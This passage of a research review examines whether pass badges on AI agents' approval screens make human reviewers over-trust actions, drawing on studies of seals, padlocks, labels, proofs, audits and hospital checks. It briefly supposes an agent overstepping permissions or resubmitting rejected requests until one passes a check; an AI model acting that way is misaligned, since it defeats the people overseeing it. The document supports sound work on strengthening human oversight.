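The survey doesn't contradict the idea that badges make people less careful, because every change in the acceptance questions had passed its tests. Reviewers might examine AI code more closely than human code, but less closely than they would if it had no pass marks. Two-thirds also said they want the tests to pass before they begin reviewing AI code. For them, a pass mark is a reason to start reviewing a change that might otherwise get no review.

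Experiments on authorship labels partly test whether people behave as they say. The results are mixed, according to a summary by Rahman and colleagues. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written. Tang and colleagues found that 28 people put more effort into some kinds of checking when they knew that a language model had written the code. Singh and colleagues ran the largest experiment, which asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision. Telling developers that an AI had written it made no detectable difference, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

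People's reports about their own care have some value. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 16 programmers fixed one hidden defect and missed the other. They rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect. But programmers who generally gave high ratings hadn't necessarily checked more than those who gave low ones. The survey's respondents also each compared two cases, so they may well be right that they look harder at AI code. The programmers were rating work they had just finished, though, which is easier than describing general habits.

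The experiments deserve more weight than the survey on how many errors get through, because survey respondents didn't have to find any. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, even though the commands had no badge. Reviewers in the survey said that passing tests isn't enough, but the programmers in the coding study had read the same thing in their instructions and still missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects.

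## Is a badge for one property read as approval of the whole action?

A reviewer can read an approval screen carefully and still approve the wrong deletion because they misunderstand a badge. Suppose an agent asks to delete old backups and the screen shows "Policy check passed". The badge means that the agent is allowed to delete them, but a reviewer may take it to mean that deleting them is a good idea. Reading the screen for longer won't correct that misunderstanding. It matters most when an action is allowed but unwise, because checks rarely test whether an action is wise and the reviewer is often the only safeguard left.

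A failed check is a good reason to stop a deletion, but passing the check removes only that reason and leaves all the others, including the migration.

In the earlier worked example, with out-of-scope errors at 1%, 12 of the 30 bad actions were among the 982 that passed the check. A reviewer who thinks the check covers everything would expect it to catch 27 of the 30 and miss three. They would put the chance that a passed action is bad at about 0.3%, when it is really 1.2%. They would underestimate the chance of an out-of-scope error by a factor of ten, expecting about 0.1% instead of 1%.

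### Seals on online shops

In the 1990s, the American and Canadian accountants' institutes created WebTrust, a seal for online shops whose business and security practices an accountant had examined. The seal didn't cover the quality of the goods, but the Journal of Accountancy warned that shoppers might assume it did. Accountants already called this problem the "expectation gap", the difference between accountants' actual responsibilities and what the public thinks they are.

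Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust SM Assurances*, asked 106 accounting students to consider a company selling online. The seal raised the students' opinion of the products, which it didn't cover, without increasing their confidence in the business and security practices it did cover. Perceived product quality was also the most important influence on whether they would buy from a site with the seal, so the seal may have swayed them mainly by improving their opinion of products nobody had checked. A study of this size could easily miss a modest effect on confidence in the practices, but that wouldn't explain why the students thought better of the products.

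Kirlappos and Sasse (2012), in *Security Education against Phishing*, watched 36 people choose between six websites selling festival tickets. The participants had five minutes and £60, and could keep whatever they didn't spend unless they picked a fraudulent site. Afterwards, 13 of them said that logos had affected their choice, but none could explain why a logo made a site trustworthy. Six trusted the VeriSign security logo because they had seen it on other sites they trusted. One participant reasoned, "They accept Visa, MasterCard, and American Express, so they must be real." Only two people checked whether the logos were links or showed a valid registration number.

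Some people also trusted a site because they knew the brand for something else. Five had read venue reviews on one of the sites but had never bought tickets there. The researchers think this was a halo effect, in which a good reputation for one thing spreads to another. They relied on what people said after choosing and didn't compare the same site with and without a logo, so they can't say how many choices the logos changed.

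Companies can encourage this kind of thinking. The security writer Troy Hunt describes a cashback site that answered a question about the safety of customers' bank details by pointing to the two security logos at the bottom of its page.

### The browser padlock

For decades, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted (HTTPS) connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering data sent between the browser and the site. It doesn't protect users from a dishonest site, because fraudsters can encrypt connections too. By late 2018, 49% of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had a padlock, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security (2018). In a 2017 survey, more than 80% of respondents thought the green padlock meant that a site was legitimate or safe.

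Three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, later studied the padlock in more detail. In *It builds trust with the customers*, they showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. When the picture included the padlock, 74% said they would probably go ahead with an order. With no icon in its place, only 50% said so. The researchers assigned the icons at random, so the missing padlock probably caused the drop. But the drop isn't evidence that people misunderstood the padlock, because an unencrypted connection is a good reason not to give a shop your card number even if you know what a padlock means.

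The survey's questions about meaning are better evidence. Only 11% of people said the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections. These figures probably exaggerate the confusion, since people could tick several answers, and "the website is secure" might be a loose way of describing an encrypted connection. But 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, which is harder to explain away.

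Misreading the padlock can also lead people to do something harmful. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, which the Google researchers cite, more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of encryption. The signs were accurate, so this is close to the backup case, where a correct badge helps a bad action get approved.

Yet in an older experiment by Schechter and colleagues, everyone entered their banking password even after the researchers had removed the padlock. In the Google survey, only 44% of the people who saw a padlock mentioned it when explaining how they had judged the shop. The padlock may reassure the people who notice it while many others ignore it. That partly supports the view that labels affect people very little.

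Google tried redesigning the padlock in 2016, but the 11% figure comes from 2021, according to TechSpot. In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. According to Bitdefender, Google wanted people to treat security as the normal state of a site, and most phishing sites already used HTTPS. The padlock also no longer distinguished one site from another, because more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows were encrypted.

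Chrome now draws attention to insecure connections, which are the exception. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October that the browser asks all users for permission before making one. Few people should find this tiresome, since the median user in the trial described in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome limits the number by not repeating warnings about insecure sites that someone visits regularly, and by excluding private addresses such as a home router's.

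A company could do the same with its agent's approval screen. If nearly every request carries a green mark, the mark is of little use, so it would make sense to remove it and flag only the risky requests.

### When the lack of a warning looks like a pass

Flagging only risky actions removes the badge, but reviewers may start to treat a missing flag as a badge. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found this with misinformation warnings and called it the implied truth effect. When some posts carry a warning, people trust the others more because they assume those passed a fact check. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) reports a similar worry from one participant, who thought that software that highlights fallacies in a text might make readers assume the rest was fine.

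The effect does harm only if the warnings miss something. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested warning labels on 2,049 people. In the groups that saw warnings, every false post had one, so anyone who trusted the unlabelled posts more was right to. A screen that flags risky actions can't catch every bad one. In the worked example, most of the bad actions that pass are ones the check could never have flagged.

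In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the problem with badges, because the label described one thing and participants judged another. In April 2025, they showed 1,354 people in Europe and the United States 24 social media posts, each pairing a claim with an image. Half the claims were true. AI had generated half the images for the true claims and half for the false ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The researchers told the two labeled groups that the labels concerned how the images were made, then asked everyone whether the claims were true.

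People used the labels to judge the claims. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But labels also made them more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made ones. By a rough calculation from the published model, correct answers fell by about five percentage points for those true claims and three points for those false ones.

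Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, where 0 means guessing. The difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = .046), so it's safer to conclude that the labels didn't help than that they did harm.

The drop for false claims with human-made images is the more worrying result for approval screens. Most of those images had no label, and people seem to have taken that as a sign that the claim was true. Reviewers could likewise trust a deletion because it has no flag. The drop for true claims suggests the opposite problem, since a flag about an unusual permission might lead a reviewer to reject a sensible action.

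It can be reasonable to let a label about one property influence a judgement about another. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. Those sites mostly examine doubtful claims, but people may well have learned from experience that AI images often accompany false stories. Similarly, an agent that oversteps its permissions may be more likely to make unwise choices. If so, a passed policy check is weak evidence that the action is wise, but it would be a mistake to treat it as strong evidence.

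A missing flag may still reassure people less than a green mark does. In the padlock survey, 44% of those who saw the padlock mentioned it as an important sign, while only 6% of people mentioned the absence of a warning. That's a point in favour of flagging only the risky actions. But these people saw a single web page, and a reviewer working through a queue would see flagged and unflagged requests side by side, which could make a missing flag more noticeable. People also can't always say what influenced them.

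### A proof of the wrong property

Formal proof is the hardest case because the check itself is beyond doubt. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do, but it can't show that the specification matches what people actually need.

Tausch and colleagues give an example of a property that someone might prove about a robo-advisor. In words, the program should recommend low-risk portfolios to risk-averse users, and should recommend riskier ones only to users who say they are comfortable with risk. They suggest writing this as a formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

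For every user x: (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) and (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)))

Here f(x) stands for the program's recommendation to user x, and the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second".

The formula doesn't quite match the words, because it leaves out the "only". Suppose a user is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking, perhaps because they skipped the question. Neither half of the formula applies to them, so a program could put all of their savings into high-risk shares and a solver would still correctly report that it has the stated property. The problem disappears if every user has to be classed as one or the other, but the proof wouldn't show whether they are.

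Even a corrected formula would leave out most of what makes financial advice good. For example, a cautious user who needs the money next month might be better off not investing at all. People who read that FinBot was mathematically verified felt they understood it better, but they could not have learned about gaps like these from what they read.

Computer-checked mathematics has the same limit. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a language called Lean so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, readers don't need to check the reasoning themselves, but they still need to read the theorem and its definitions to see whether the theorem means what they think it means.

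In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 50 − 80 = 0. Suppose a programmer stores bank balances as natural numbers and proves that no balance ever falls below zero. The proof is correct, but only because natural numbers can't be negative. A customer with £50 could still withdraw £80 and have a balance of £0, leaving the bank £30 short. Anyone who saw "verified: accounts can never be overdrawn" would probably think the program prevented that withdrawal.

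This gap is usually easier to close in mathematics than in a company's operations. Mathematicians agree on the statement of a famous conjecture long before anyone proves it, and many of them can compare the Lean version with the original. Nobody has an agreed statement of what makes a deletion wise, and a rule such as "never delete a backup that somebody will need" depends on plans that may not be written down.

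### Do experts make the same mistake?

Most of this evidence comes from shoppers and social media users, who have little reason to know what a seal or label covers. An engineer who helped write the policy check knows that it looks at permissions and dates. They might give "policy check passed" as little weight in judging the migration as they would give a clean spellcheck in judging an argument. Most of the code reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they need more evidence before approving AI code, so experienced people may already read badges this way.

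The padlock survey offers some support. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Understanding the padlock may have made people more cautious, though most who understood it still trusted the shop. They weren't necessarily wrong to trust it, because the shop looked professional and they may have had other reasons.

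The comparison is also less reliable than it looks. The 75% comes from only about 30 people if understanding the padlock was as rare among those who mentioned it as in the whole survey. The published significance test covers 566 people, roughly twice as many as mentioned the padlock, so it's unclear what the test compares.

Some technical knowledge doesn't seem to stop people from reading too much into a badge. Half of Kirlappos and Sasse's participants had designed a website, and none of those swayed by logos could explain why the logos mattered. Houston and Taylor's participants were studying accounting, and they still thought better of products because of an accountants' seal. But these participants were students and hobbyists, so the results may not apply to an engineer who uses the same check every day.

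Professionals can also disagree about what their own checks cover. American standard setters issued new auditing standards in 1988, partly to narrow the expectation gap between accountants and the public. Specht and Sandlin report in *Auditor Perceptions Of SAS 99* that a 1992 study found a second gap, between the standard setters and practising accountants. The study concerned two standards on errors, irregularities and illegal acts by clients. This suggests that a reviewer and the team that wrote a policy check could have different ideas of its scope, though such disagreement isn't the same as reading too much into the check.

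Even researchers who study verification can write as if a proof covered more than it does. Tausch and colleagues, whose team includes computer scientists, explain that a proof guarantees particular properties. But after giving their formula about risk, they write that a system satisfying it "can be employed in real world safely". They may only have been simplifying for readers in other fields. A busy reviewer could easily infer from one proved property that the whole system is safe.

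Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is probably the most relevant evidence on people who know what a check covers. The programmers knew the tests were limited, but when they missed a hidden defect, they were still usually confident in the code. The passed tests may not have caused that confidence, though, and many of the participants weren't experts. Researchers don't seem to have run a similar experiment with experienced engineers approving an agent's actions.

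Even an engineer who reads the badge correctly could approve the deletion. An engineer who knows that the policy check didn't cover other projects has a reason to ask about them, but still has to think of the migration or find someone who knows about it.

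## Do compliance procedures replace judgement inside organisations?

Whether an engineer who suspects that a policy check missed something spends twenty minutes finding out depends partly on what the company rewards. Suppose managers track how quickly engineers clear the agent's requests, and auditors confirm that every approved request had passed its check. An engineer who holds up the deletion of the backups to ask about other projects looks slow and gets no credit for asking, while one who approves it can show that they followed the procedure.

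Over time, people in such a company might do whatever passes the gate and stop asking whether an action makes sense. Or they might treat the gate as a formality and make the real decisions separately. The compliance records would look the same in both cases, but the backups are safer in the second, because somebody is still judging whether an action makes sense.

Most of the evidence on this comes from website seals, security audits and hospitals. None of it tests a badge on an AI agent's action, so it can only suggest how a company might behave once it relies on such badges.

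### Procedures for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures improve the work. An organisation with the usual departments and safeguards looks well run, which helps it attract support and avoid accusations of negligence. But general rules don't always fit the case at hand. For example, a government curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom.

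Many organisations keep rules on paper but let their staff work around them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They do this because enforcing every rule strictly would make them do some of their work badly, and openly dropping the rules would lose them support. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely, since that would expose the gap, and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

Meyer and Rowan think the informal side of an organisation often keeps it running, because committed staff quietly sort out the problems that the rules can't handle. People in a decoupled organisation therefore still use their judgement, but at points other than those set out in the procedure.

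That's fairly reassuring about a school, where the teachers who work around the rules know the pupils, but less so when an AI agent does the work and the reviewer is the only person involved. If the reviewer treats approval as a formality, there may be nobody who knows about the migration.

Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory and did not measure how often decoupling happens. They expect it mainly where results are hard to judge. It is easy to see whether a program runs, for example, but a company may never find out whether most of its approvals were wise.

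In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described how auditors examine an organisation's controls because they can't watch everything it does. They check whether it has a policy, who signed it and whether the records show that staff followed it. Organisations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. An auditor could confirm that every backup deletion had a passed check and a named approver without learning whether any deletion was a good idea.

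Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three criticisms of *The Audit Society*: it concentrated on the UK, it tended to pick cases where auditing had already had the effects it described, and it didn't explain why those effects persist. The choice of cases matters most here, because someone who studies only organisations where auditing went wrong can't tell how often it does. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, had already proposed a model of how the effects persist, in which auditing can also make the work more valuable.

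### A seal that attracted less trustworthy websites

Certification can also go wrong because of who applies for it. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most visited. Edelman judged the sites using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software filled in sign-up forms with single-use email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads to look for spyware.

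By these tests, 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Sites that visitors have reason to doubt gain the most from a seal, so they have the strongest reason to buy one. The certifier has to check carefully to reject these sites and keep the seal a good sign. TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' descriptions of themselves and on complaints from users. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything. The sites it certified also paid its fees.

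A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew only these figures should have been more worried after seeing the seal.

Part of the gap arises because sites with sign-up forms or downloads are more likely to buy a seal and also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. By a rough calculation from Edelman's published model, certified sites in this group were about one and a half times as likely as uncertified ones to be untrustworthy, compared with more than twice as likely among all sites.

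The seal also seems to have got worse as it became more popular. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. That figure is lower than the 5.4% above, apparently because it also counts members outside the most visited sites. Edelman judged all the sites by their recent behaviour, so the comparison assumes that they hadn't changed. If he's right, the good reputation of the early members helped sell the seal to worse ones.

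TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true even if Edelman is right, since a site could rewrite its privacy policy and keep sending junk mail. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site sent or what its downloads contained, so the seal didn't cover much of what SiteAdvisor looked for. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, thinks these are the things users care about. His results show that the seal was a poor guide to a site's safety, but not that the certified sites were breaking TRUSTe's rules.

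There is separate evidence that TRUSTe didn't always check. The US Federal Trade Commission fined it $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 sites show its seal without assessing them adequately, according to Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*

A stricter privacy seal, BBBOnLine, seemed to do better. Three of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy. The same number of uncertified sites would include about seven on average, so the difference could be chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but it was slow and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote. It then stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. A careful certifier may struggle to survive if companies can get a similar-looking seal more easily.

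Adverse selection is a bigger worry for certificates that cover a whole AI agent than for badges on its actions. A vendor can choose whether to apply for a certificate and which certifier to use. An agent's actions all go through the same policy check, so badges are less likely to go disproportionately to the worst ones. Some adverse selection could still occur if the agent can keep revising a rejected request until a version passes.

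### Security problems under full compliance

Many American organisations must follow security standards, and auditors check that they do. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed such a standard exactly. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, divided up three standards for federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid, and read them line by line.

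They found 148 problems and rated each by how likely it was to occur and how much damage it could do. Three were extremely high risk, 25 high, 60 moderate and 60 low. They then showed 49 of the problems to four outside experts. In the table, "confirmed" means an expert had seen the problem or its consequences in a real organisation, and "plausible" means the expert hadn't seen it but thought it could happen elsewhere.

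| Standard | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 148 | 28 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The experts all worked in compliance, and one had helped to write the grid standards. Their agreement is more convincing because they had some reason to play the problems down. But they saw 25 of the 28 most serious problems and only 24 of the other 120, so they might not have confirmed three-quarters of the whole list. The share they confirmed also varied widely between standards. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine problems, partly because other standards in the same family cover some of the gaps.

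One of the high-risk problems is that the tax standard describes how to restore backups after an attack but doesn't require anyone to check them first. A technician who followed it exactly could restore a copy that the attacker had already infected, and an auditor would find nothing wrong.

A good technician can still check the backups when no instruction says to, but other rules actively discouraged good decisions. The payment card standard required extra audit checks if a company had installed certain kinds of monitoring, so installing them gave the auditor more to find fault with. The researchers rated this low risk. The tax standard required regular password changes, which can lead people to write their passwords down near their desks. An organisation free to use its own judgement might have made better choices.

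The grid expert said that companies could be fined for violations they had found and reported themselves, so the safest course was to do the minimum and not look too hard. An engineer might reason the same way about the backups if the company treated every question about an approved action as evidence that the check had failed.

Compliance also takes time. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one tax-data audit. An assessor of payment card security told the researchers that companies often put off fixing known weaknesses until just before an inspection. Passing doesn't guarantee safety. Auditors certified the retailer Target under the card standard in September 2013, and it had a large data breach that November.

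But the New York officials still used their own judgement. They rejected two of the problems because their own practice went further than the standard. They also had a board that considered how each proposed change would affect the security of the whole system before an administrator could make it. A similar board with a wider brief might have connected the deletion with the migration. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) also describes organisations adding their own security measures to fill gaps in the standards.

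None of this evidence shows the standards' overall effect. Stevens and colleagues looked for problems that remain even when an organisation complies perfectly, and didn't compare organisations with and without a standard. A company without one might well have had all the same problems and many more.

### Checklists and double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals provide a better test, because researchers can count deaths and medication errors before and after a procedure becomes compulsory. The best-known case is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist, which includes confirming the patient's identity and the operation. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff began using it, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Thousands of hospitals then adopted it.

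From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after each one introduced a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

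The checklist may still have saved lives. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths in three months of surgery. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of dying to a 3% increase. But they rule out the near-halving of deaths found in the 2009 study, at least for Ontario's mix of patients, most of whom went home the same day.

Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial about the results, and The Hospitalist ran extracts from it under the heading *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the boxes were supposed to prompt, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. Or they may have used the checklist properly, and it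 does less than the early study suggested. Ontario's records don't show which explanation is correct.

Urbach, Dimick and colleagues debated this in 2019 in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who worked on the original study, blame the way governments introduced the checklist. England made it compulsory early without helping hospitals to use it. The paperwork was excellent, but hospitals used the checklist inconsistently. Scotland gave hospitals careful support, and deaths after surgery fell by 39% during its safety programme, with no similar fall among patients who didn't have surgery.

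Poor support doesn't fully explain the Ontario results, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had training or another special programme when they introduced the checklist. The training may have been superficial.

David Urbach and Justin Dimick think that selection explains the better results elsewhere. At one Dutch hospital, deaths didn't fall significantly overall, but patients whose checklists were complete had less than half the odds of dying. A team rushing to save someone is probably more likely to leave the form unfinished, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but not across the state. Haynes and Gawande accept that such programmes may attract the teams most able to improve, but reply that even those teams need a tool to improve with.

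Urbach and Dimick still want surgeons to use checklists, because checklists improve teamwork and involve nurses more. Checklists differ greatly from verification badges because they prompt people to talk to each other before they act, whereas a badge shows that something has already happened.

There's no sign in Ontario of the rise in patient deaths one would expect if a compulsory checklist had seriously damaged surgeons' judgement. The results are a better warning about compliance figures, because a hospital can report near-perfect use of a safety procedure without patients doing measurably better. A company that counts approvals could also mistake high compliance for better results.

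Reading a badge is more like a medication double-check, in which one nurse prepares a dose and a second nurse confirms it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, reports a study in which Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses directly. The nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, meaning that the second nurse worked from the original order without knowing the first nurse's answer.

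In most of the others, the second nurse had already seen or heard the first nurse's conclusion. These checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review suggests that a nurse who already knows the answer tends to confirm it. A reviewer who sees "policy check passed" before looking at the deletion is in much the same position, although the answer comes from a machine.

The observations included too few independent checks to show whether such checks would have worked. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites an earlier review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than a single check. Most of the studies in that review hadn't established whether the nurses worked independently. The intensive care study found a 30% lower risk of missed doses when nurses double-checked, but it didn't assign the checks at random, so the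 prescriptions that nurses double-checked may have differed from the rest.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows in more detail how double-checks fail. The researchers watched teams treat simulated emergencies in children and recorded 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. In the other 15, the check apparently never covered that step.

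The nurses checked for about half of these errors but missed them, and might have caught them with closer attention. Their check didn't cover the rest, just as the policy check didn't cover the migration. Emergencies are harder than routine work, so nurses on an ordinary ward may do better.

### When certification goes with better results

The strongest evidence in favour of certified procedures comes from ISO 9001, an international standard for managing quality. To get the certificate, a company has to document how it works, and an outside auditor checks that it follows its own procedures. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the products are good, so in theory the process could easily become empty paperwork.

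David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, though the total cost of injuries did not.

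These results suggest that certified procedures are not only for show. Writing down how a job is done may help people notice mistakes or teach the job to someone new. But better-managed companies may also be more likely to seek the certificate, and matching can't remove every such difference. That would be the opposite of what happened with TRUSTe, perhaps because ISO 9001 takes work to obtain, which may deter companies that want a better reputation than they deserve.

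Levine and Toffel measured how well companies did but didn't measure how carefully their staff thought. A company could grow faster because of better procedures while its employees became worse at noticing the cases those procedures don't fit. That may be a good trade for most businesses, but it's a bad one where a single unusual mistake, such as losing the only backups, can outweigh the gains from years of smoother routine work.

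### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act combines a certificate with a human reviewer. Before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the Act requires a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the law's requirements. The company then puts the CE mark, also used on toys and electrical goods, on the system. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the company carries out the assessment itself.

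Article 14 adds that people must be able to oversee the system while it's in use. The article names automation bias and requires companies to provide these systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of it. The lawmakers clearly expected systems with a CE mark to still need human judgement.

Article 14 may rely too much on making reviewers aware of automation bias. In Skitka's flight experiments, students who had learned about omission errors made just as many of them as students who hadn't. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers have to catch. A company can much more easily show an assessor a paragraph about automation bias in its user manual than show that its reviewers stop bad decisions. If assessors accept the manual as sufficient evidence, they will be checking paperwork about oversight, as Power would predict, and Green's complaint about policies that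 rely on ineffective reviewers would apply too.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that accountants verify an AI's evidence and reasoning, then document their own conclusion. But they warn that compulsory verification can "become ceremonial", and that a process can be easy to audit and still produce poor judgements. They haven't yet tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgement.

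Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company therefore can't rely on the original date alone to determine whether it already has to comply.

The agent that deletes old backups probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, unless it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure. So for most companies, neither the conformity assessment nor Article 14 would apply to it, regardless of when those requirements take effect, and managers would have to decide for themselves how much an engineer should check before approving a deletion.

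## Can the label or the review procedure keep reviewers careful?

If a better screen or procedure stopped reviewers from relying too much on badges, the dispute would be about badge design rather than badges themselves. Researchers have changed what reviewers see, when they see it, how much work it takes to object and what they are asked to approve. Several of these changes reduce over-reliance, but the most promising one stopped helping once people had practised. Most of the experiments also used an AI's answer to a question rather than a badge on an agent's action.

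### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers asked paid raters whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already checked each sentence by searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers divided the raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

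The table covers the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. The fact-checker's verdict was right on only about 60% of them. The screen warned raters that the verdict could be wrong.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
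| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing raters the verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also did harm. Showing the search results and quotations helped less but did no detectable harm. Raters who saw them were slightly more accurate than unaided raters even when the AI was wrong, though that difference could be due to chance.

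One group saw only the verdict, on the screen most like a badge. These raters did better than unaided ones when the verdict was right and not significantly worse when it was wrong. A bare verdict may be less persuasive than one with an argument attached. But with about 72 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in performance.

In the backups case, showing evidence would mean replacing "policy check passed" with the facts behind it, such as the permission and the expiry dates. That would help a reviewer catch a misread date, but the reviewer couldn't learn about the migration from either fact. For that, the screen would need to show evidence about consequences, such as which projects have used the store recently. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw that kind of evidence without a verdict approved less than half as many unsafe requests as those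 who saw a conventional prompt.

The benefit also faded in later experiments that Jain and colleagues ran with the same pool of raters. By then, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. An engineer who has approved an agent's requests for months is probably more like these raters after practice than before.

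### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to leave the AI's answer as it is but make people think before they accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online. Each person saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with less of it and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the pictures.

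Some people saw the suggestion straight away. Others had to decide before seeing it and could then change their answer. A third group had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a fourth saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions because they force people to think at the moment of deciding.

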